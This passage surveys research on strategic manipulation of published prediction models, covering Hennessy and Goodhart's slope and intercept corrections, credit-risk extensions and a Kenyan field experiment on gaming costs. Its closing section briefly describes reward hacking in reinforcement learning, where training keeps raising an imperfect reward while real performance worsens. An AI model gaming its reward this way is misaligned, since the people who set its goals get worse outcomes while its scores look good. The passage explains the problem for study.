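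The bias is then larger for people with larger covariates, and with several covariates it can change the rankings. For example, with slopes of 0.75 and 0.25 and *c* = 1, a firm with true values of 1 and 1 should score 1.00, and a firm with 0.5 and 3 should score 1.125. Both inflate the first covariate by 75% and the second by 25%. Their scores become about 1.63 and 1.59, so the weaker firm ranks higher.

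Lowering the intercept can't repair this, so the statistician has to change the slopes. If the published slope is *b*, people multiply the covariate by 1 + *b*/*c*, and each true unit adds *b*(1 + *b*/*c*) to the score. To reproduce an original slope of β, the statistician needs a *b* that solves

*b* + *b*²/*c* = β.

With *c* = 1, the solutions look like this:

| Original slope | Published slope | What people do to the covariate | Effect per true unit |
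|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | raise it by 50% | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| −0.16 | −0.2 | cut it by 20% | −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16 |
| −0.16 | −0.8 | cut it by 80% | −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | cut it by 50% | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| below −0.25 | none | | |

The published slope is always lower than the original. If the slope is positive, the covariate gets less weight because people will exaggerate it. A negative slope has to become more negative because people will hide part of whatever counts against them.

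An original slope of −0.16 has two solutions, and Hennessy and Goodhart don't choose between them. Both give correct predictions, but people spend *b*²*x*/2 on manipulation, which is sixteen times as much at −0.8 as at −0.2, so the milder slope is clearly better. (The slope of 0.75 also has a second solution, −1.5, but it would have people report negative values of something that is always positive.)

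A more serious limit is that a solution doesn't always exist. A steeper negative slope makes people hide more, and beyond −0.5 they hide so much that the total effect weakens. As a result, no published slope can lower the score by more than 0.25 for each true unit of the covariate. If a covariate's slope in honestly reported data is −0.30, no linear model of this kind can apply it.

### Fitting the model to gamed data

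The intercept and slope corrections are formulas for two particular kinds of cost. For other cases, such as different cost functions or people who differ from one another, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general algorithm:

1. Pick a candidate set of coefficients.
2. Work out how each person in the honest training data would have manipulated their covariates if they had faced a model with those coefficients, and replace their true covariates with the manipulated ones.
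3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the real outcomes from these altered data, adding the usual penalty.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the best.

The manipulation changes with every candidate model. A statistician who altered the data once, using the original slopes, and then fitted a new model would be preparing for a response to the original model, which won't be published. This is structural modeling in the sense of Hennessy's earlier work with Whited, where the computer also solved the firm's problem again for every guess at the parameters.

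Hennessy and Goodhart test the algorithm on the two kinds of cost for which they have already solved the problem. With fixed costs per unit, it correctly gives the original slopes and the lower intercept. With percentage costs, they write that it leads back to their slope formula. This is exactly right only if there is no penalty or if the penalty applies to the effective slope *b* + *b*²/*c*, but the algorithm as written applies it to the published slope *b*.

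The formula and the algorithm can give very different slopes. Take a single covariate whose squared values sum to 1, an unpenalized slope of 0.75, *c* = 1 and a Ridge penalty of λ = 1. Ridge on the true data halves the slope to 0.375, which the formula converts to a published slope of about 0.29. The algorithm instead minimizes (0.75 − *b* − *b*²)² + *b*², which gives a published slope of about 0.38. After manipulation, the algorithm's model has an effective slope of about 0.53 instead of 0.375. It isn't manipulation-proof in the paper's sense, because its predictions differ from those of the original Ridge model on true data. Penalizing the effective slope would make the two methods agree.

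However, the algorithm still gives an answer where the formula has none. For the covariate whose effective slope should be −0.30, with no penalty, it would produce a published slope of −0.5 and an effective slope of −0.25, the closest achievable value.

### Manipulation that gains nothing

In the income and debt example, the statistician lowers the intercept by 0.5, every applicant manipulates, and each ends up with the score they would have received in a world without manipulation. Each has also spent 0.25 on manipulation. They would all be better off if everyone stopped and the statistician restored the old intercept.

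No applicant can bring this about alone, so the waste persists even though everyone understands it. Because the published model already assumes manipulation, an applicant who reports honestly saves 0.25 but loses 0.5 from her score.

Hennessy and Goodhart argue that statisticians make this worse by penalizing too little. A statistician who cares only about accuracy raises the Ridge penalty until the gains and losses in accuracy from a further small increase balance. A slightly heavier penalty would therefore barely reduce accuracy, but it would shrink the slopes, and manipulation costs depend on the squares of the slopes. If a heavier penalty shrank both slopes in the example by 10%, each person's cost would fall by 19%, from 0.25 to about 0.20. A social planner who gave any weight to those costs would therefore choose a heavier penalty than the statistician, who doesn't bear them.

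The proof is for Ridge regression with quadratic costs per unit, and it assumes that everything people spend on manipulation is a loss to society. It shows the direction of the statistician's error but not its size, which depends on how quickly accuracy worsens under a heavier penalty and how much weight the planner gives to the applicants' costs.

Averaging several models also reduces the waste. Statisticians already do this to make predictions more stable, either by refitting one method on random samples of the data (bagging) or by combining different methods. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the slopes. Suppose one model uses only income and another uses only savings, each with a slope of 1. With *c* = 2, each person spends 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 on gaming if either model is used alone. The average of the two has a slope of 0.5 on each covariate. Halving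 a slope cuts spending on gaming that covariate to a quarter, but there are now two covariates to game, so each person spends (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125, half as much as before.

Averaging two models can cut costs by at most half if their slopes have the same sum of squares and no covariate has slopes of opposite sign in the two models. For quadratic costs, the saving is Σ(βⱼ − β′ⱼ)²/(8*c*), where β and β′ are the two sets of slopes, so it is small when both models use the same covariates with similar slopes. Lasso models can reach the full half because two of them fitted to different samples may select entirely different covariates, which Hennessy and Goodhart say happens often when data are sparse. Ridge models almost never reach it because they keep every covariate.

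## Credit scoring and the paper's place in later research, 2023–2026

In the 2023 paper, an extra point of predicted outcome is worth the same to everyone. That is rarely true of loans, where a better score matters because it lowers the interest rate. Hennessy and Andrea Gamba of Warwick Business School adapted the problem to lending in a February 2024 working paper, *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*. In their model, borrowers can inflate one covariate, such as a firm's assets relative to its debt. Borrowers can learn what to inflate because regulated lenders must be able to explain how each variable affects a score.

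The lender charges each borrower the rate at which it expects to earn exactly the riskless rate. If *p* is the predicted probability of repayment, *r* the riskless rate and *l* the share of the loan recovered after a default, the loan rate *R* satisfies

1 + *r* = *p*(1 + *R*) + (1 − *p*)*l*, so *R* = *l* + (1 + *r* − *l*)/*p* − 1.

With a riskless rate of 5% and 40% recovery on default, raising a borrower's predicted probability of repayment from 90% to 95% cuts the loan rate from 12.2% to 8.4%. Raising it from 50% to 55% cuts the rate from 70% to 58.2%. Because this second drop is about three times as large, weaker borrowers have more reason to manipulate the prediction.

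In one of Gamba and Hennessy's numerical examples, the true repayment probability is 0.5 + 0.25*x*, where the covariate *x* runs from 0 to 1.8. The riskless rate is zero, the lender recovers half of a defaulted loan, and manipulation has a quadratic cost with *c* = 1. If the lender publishes the true formula as its scoring model, the weakest borrower inflates *x* by about 0.36 and the strongest by about 0.13. The weakest borrower then appears 59% likely to repay instead of 50%, and pays about 35% interest instead of the 50% that would reflect the true risk.

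Suppose the lender now refits the model on the manipulated data. The true gap between the weakest and strongest borrowers is 1.80, but the reported gap is only 1.57. The same difference in repayment is spread over a shorter range, so the estimated slope rises by about 14%. The intercept falls from 0.50 to about 0.41 to offset the general inflation. (If *x* had never predicted repayment, its slope would stay at zero however much people inflated it.)

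The refitted model is almost as accurate as the original was on unmanipulated data. Its mean squared error is less than 0.00001 higher, compared with an unavoidable error of about 0.18. In this example, nearly all the harm comes from continuing to use the old model. But the example assumes that every borrower has the same manipulation cost, which keeps them correctly ranked.

### Why the slope can rise

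In the February 2024 abstract, Gamba and Hennessy wrote that the intercept, the slope or both "shift down" when borrowers respond to a model fitted on honest data. At least one must fall, or the refitted model would overpredict everyone's repayment. But the slope often rises, as their plots for quadratic costs already showed.

A revised abstract in a Northern Finance Association programme, probably for the September 2024 conference, emphasizes the rising slope. It lacks the authors' names, but it repeats so much of the earlier wording that it is almost certainly theirs. This version drops fixed-size manipulation and lets borrowers differ in how much they care about interest rates. The slope now rises unless those differences are large enough.

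As in the example above, weaker borrowers inflate more, which steepens the estimated slope. But if some borrowers inflate much more than others with the same true *x*, the report becomes a noisier measure of *x*, and noise in a covariate flattens its estimated slope.

The paper seems to be unpublished. Neither Hennessy's July 2026 CV on the London Business School website nor Andrea Gamba's page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it as published or forthcoming.

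### Refitting the model or planning ahead

A lender that refits its model every year may eventually reach one that no longer changes. Borrowers respond to the published coefficients, and refitting on the resulting data gives the same coefficients. Gamba and Hennessy call this a Nash model, after John Nash's equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best response to the other's. Its slope can't be zero if the true covariate is informative. With a slope of zero, borrowers would have no reason to manipulate the covariate, so refitting would show that it predicts repayment.

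Annual refitting doesn't always get there. According to the revised abstract, it converges if manipulation is expensive enough.

A Stackelberg model, named after an economist who studied markets where one firm moves first, accounts in advance for how borrowers will react to its publication. Like the general algorithm in the 2023 paper, it is the candidate that predicts best after people have responded to it. The lender must commit to the model it picks, because once borrowers have submitted their reports, other coefficients would usually fit those reports better.

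In Gamba and Hennessy's calculations, the two approaches gave virtually identical coefficients when costs were quadratic. The results were quite different when each borrower could only inflate the covariate by a fixed amount or leave it alone, with a random and private cost of inflating it.

In that setting, manipulation does the most damage when only some people do it. A lender who sees a reported value of 0.7 can't tell whether the true value is 0.7 or 0.5 with 0.2 added. If everyone adds 0.2, the lender can correct the predictions completely by lowering the intercept, as in the 2023 paper.

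One of their examples shows how a lender might lead every borrower to inflate *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. The model is a logit, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, with an intercept of zero. At a published slope of 0.2, about 59% of borrowers at the bottom of the range and 48% at the top would inflate *x*. At a slope of 1, everyone at the bottom and more than 99% at the top would do so. If the lender then lowers the intercept to correct for the inflation, everyone's starting score falls, which makes manipulation more valuable still, and the remaining borrowers inflate *x* too.

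If a covariate only weakly predicts repayment, a lender does best to publish a slope that is too flat, which discourages manipulation. If the covariate is a strong predictor, most people will manipulate it anyway, and the lender may do better to publish a slope that is too steep, so that the rest manipulate it too.

This helps accuracy but hurts borrowers, who all spend resources inflating a number that the lender then deflates. Hennessy and Goodhart identified the same waste in 2023. The result also depends on everyone inflating by the same amount, which is hard to imagine with real company accounts. It does not appear in the revised abstract, where costs are quadratic and the lender always discourages manipulation by slightly raising the intercept and lowering the slope. A higher intercept helps because borrowers who already look safe gain less from looking safer.

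Gamba and Hennessy treat repayment as depending only on the true covariate, so a better score saves a borrower money but does not make default less likely. Recent evidence suggests that this is wrong for some people. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a 14-day cut-off in how scoring systems count credit inquiries. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default did not change among consumers with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those who already had negative marks on their records. For the second group, they estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. A weak borrower who inflates a score may therefore become slightly less likely to default.

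### When some people find manipulation easier

Unlike Hennessy and Goodhart, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik let manipulation costs differ between people, in *Muddled Information*, and *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

For example, two applicants might face a published slope of 1. One has a true covariate of 3.00 and a cost parameter of 1, so she inflates the covariate by 1.00. The other has a true covariate of 3.75 and a cost parameter of 4, so he inflates it by 0.25. Because both report 4.00, the lender cannot separate them by changing the intercept or slope.

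A flatter slope helps. At a slope of 0.5, each applicant inflates half as much, and they report 3.50 and 3.875, which puts them in the right order. The lender loses some accuracy because 0.5 understates how much the covariate matters, but gets more informative reports. In Frankel and Kartik's model, as Gamba and Hennessy describe it, a lender who can commit to a slope always chooses one below the honest slope.

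### Measuring the costs in Kenya

The best evidence on actual manipulation costs comes from a field experiment by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight. They wrote the first version of their paper in 2018, before Hennessy and Goodhart's appeared, and have revised it several times. In the experiment, described in the 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 1,557 people in Kenya installed a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan.

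Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describe the design in the August online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The app gave each participant a randomly chosen challenge every week. Control weeks had no task, so the data showed normal behavior. In other weeks, the app paid for one behavior, for example three shillings for each text sent in the evening. The size of the response shows how costly that behavior is to change.

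In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants were assessed with a standard prediction rule and others with a "strategy-robust" one, which the researchers had fitted expecting that people would try to manipulate it. Only some participants saw the formula, with sliders for trying out different behavior.

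The estimated costs varied greatly between behaviors. The last column below uses the 2023 paper's rule that people change a behavior by the reward divided by *c*, and ignores differences between people.

| Behavior | Estimated *c*, in US cents | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | about 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | about 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | about 1 |

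A rule that relies on texts is therefore much easier to game than one that relies on calls. For behaviors that people hardly changed, such as the share of time spent near the research office, the estimates are in the billions.

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) reported that revealing the formula reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 17% on average, but that of robust rules by only 6%. (The 2020 version gave 23% and about 8%.) In the October 2025 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight again favored the robust approach for linear rules.

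The benefit of the robust rule depends on what is being predicted. The 2026 appendix gives the errors that the estimated model of behavior predicts, in dollars of payment. When the rules predict income, revealing the formula raises the standard rule's error from 3.57 to 3.88 and the robust rule's from 3.58 only to 3.59. When they predict whether someone scored above the median on an intelligence test, all the errors are between 4.97 and 4.99, so the lender's choice of rule hardly matters.

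These results support the 2023 paper's approach of correcting for manipulation in advance, but not its assumption of equal costs. Björkegren and colleagues found that people differed widely in their ability to manipulate. People who called themselves tech-savvy found it easier, but much of the variation had no observed explanation. The robust rules still worked, which suggests that a correction based on rough estimates can be worth making.

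Learning the costs is slow, though, because bringing in participants and running the single-behavior challenges took 19 weeks. To test whether a lender could use less data, Björkegren and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen week of incentives per person. Averaged over many such draws, the cost estimates for different behaviors were almost the same as in the full data, with a correlation of 0.9987. But the parameter for differences between people became too imprecise to be useful, averaging 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with −0.083 in the full data.

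They also estimated the costs of faking behavior by survey. The answers implied that calls were 1.4 times as costly to fake as texts, whereas the experiment had found a ratio of almost 14. Even so, a robust income rule based on the survey had a predicted error of 3.64 once people knew the formula, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs gave. For the intelligence rule, the survey costs gave no improvement.

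Many companies avoid the problem by keeping their formulas secret and refitting them when they stop working. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that refitting could converge slowly or not at all. Refitting also means the lender learns about each new trick by making bad loans.

### Use in AI research

The 2023 paper has had a small place in AI research. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites it but studies a different problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and the reward usually only approximates what the designers want. Training at first improves both the reward and performance on the real goal, but past some point, more training can keep raising the reward while performance on the real goal gets worse.

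Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections all rely on a person, such as a borrower, who weighs the cost of each lie against its benefit. The reinforcement learning case has no such person. The training process itself optimizes an imperfect objective too far, so the remedy is to improve the objective or stop training earlier, and knowing people's manipulation costs would not help.

The two problems can occur together, for instance if a company trains a system on customer ratings, some of which sellers have faked. The 2023 paper would then apply to the sellers' faking, but not to what the system does with honest ratings.

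Hennessy's CV lists no work on AI safety or governance, and no public statement of his on either subject has come to light.
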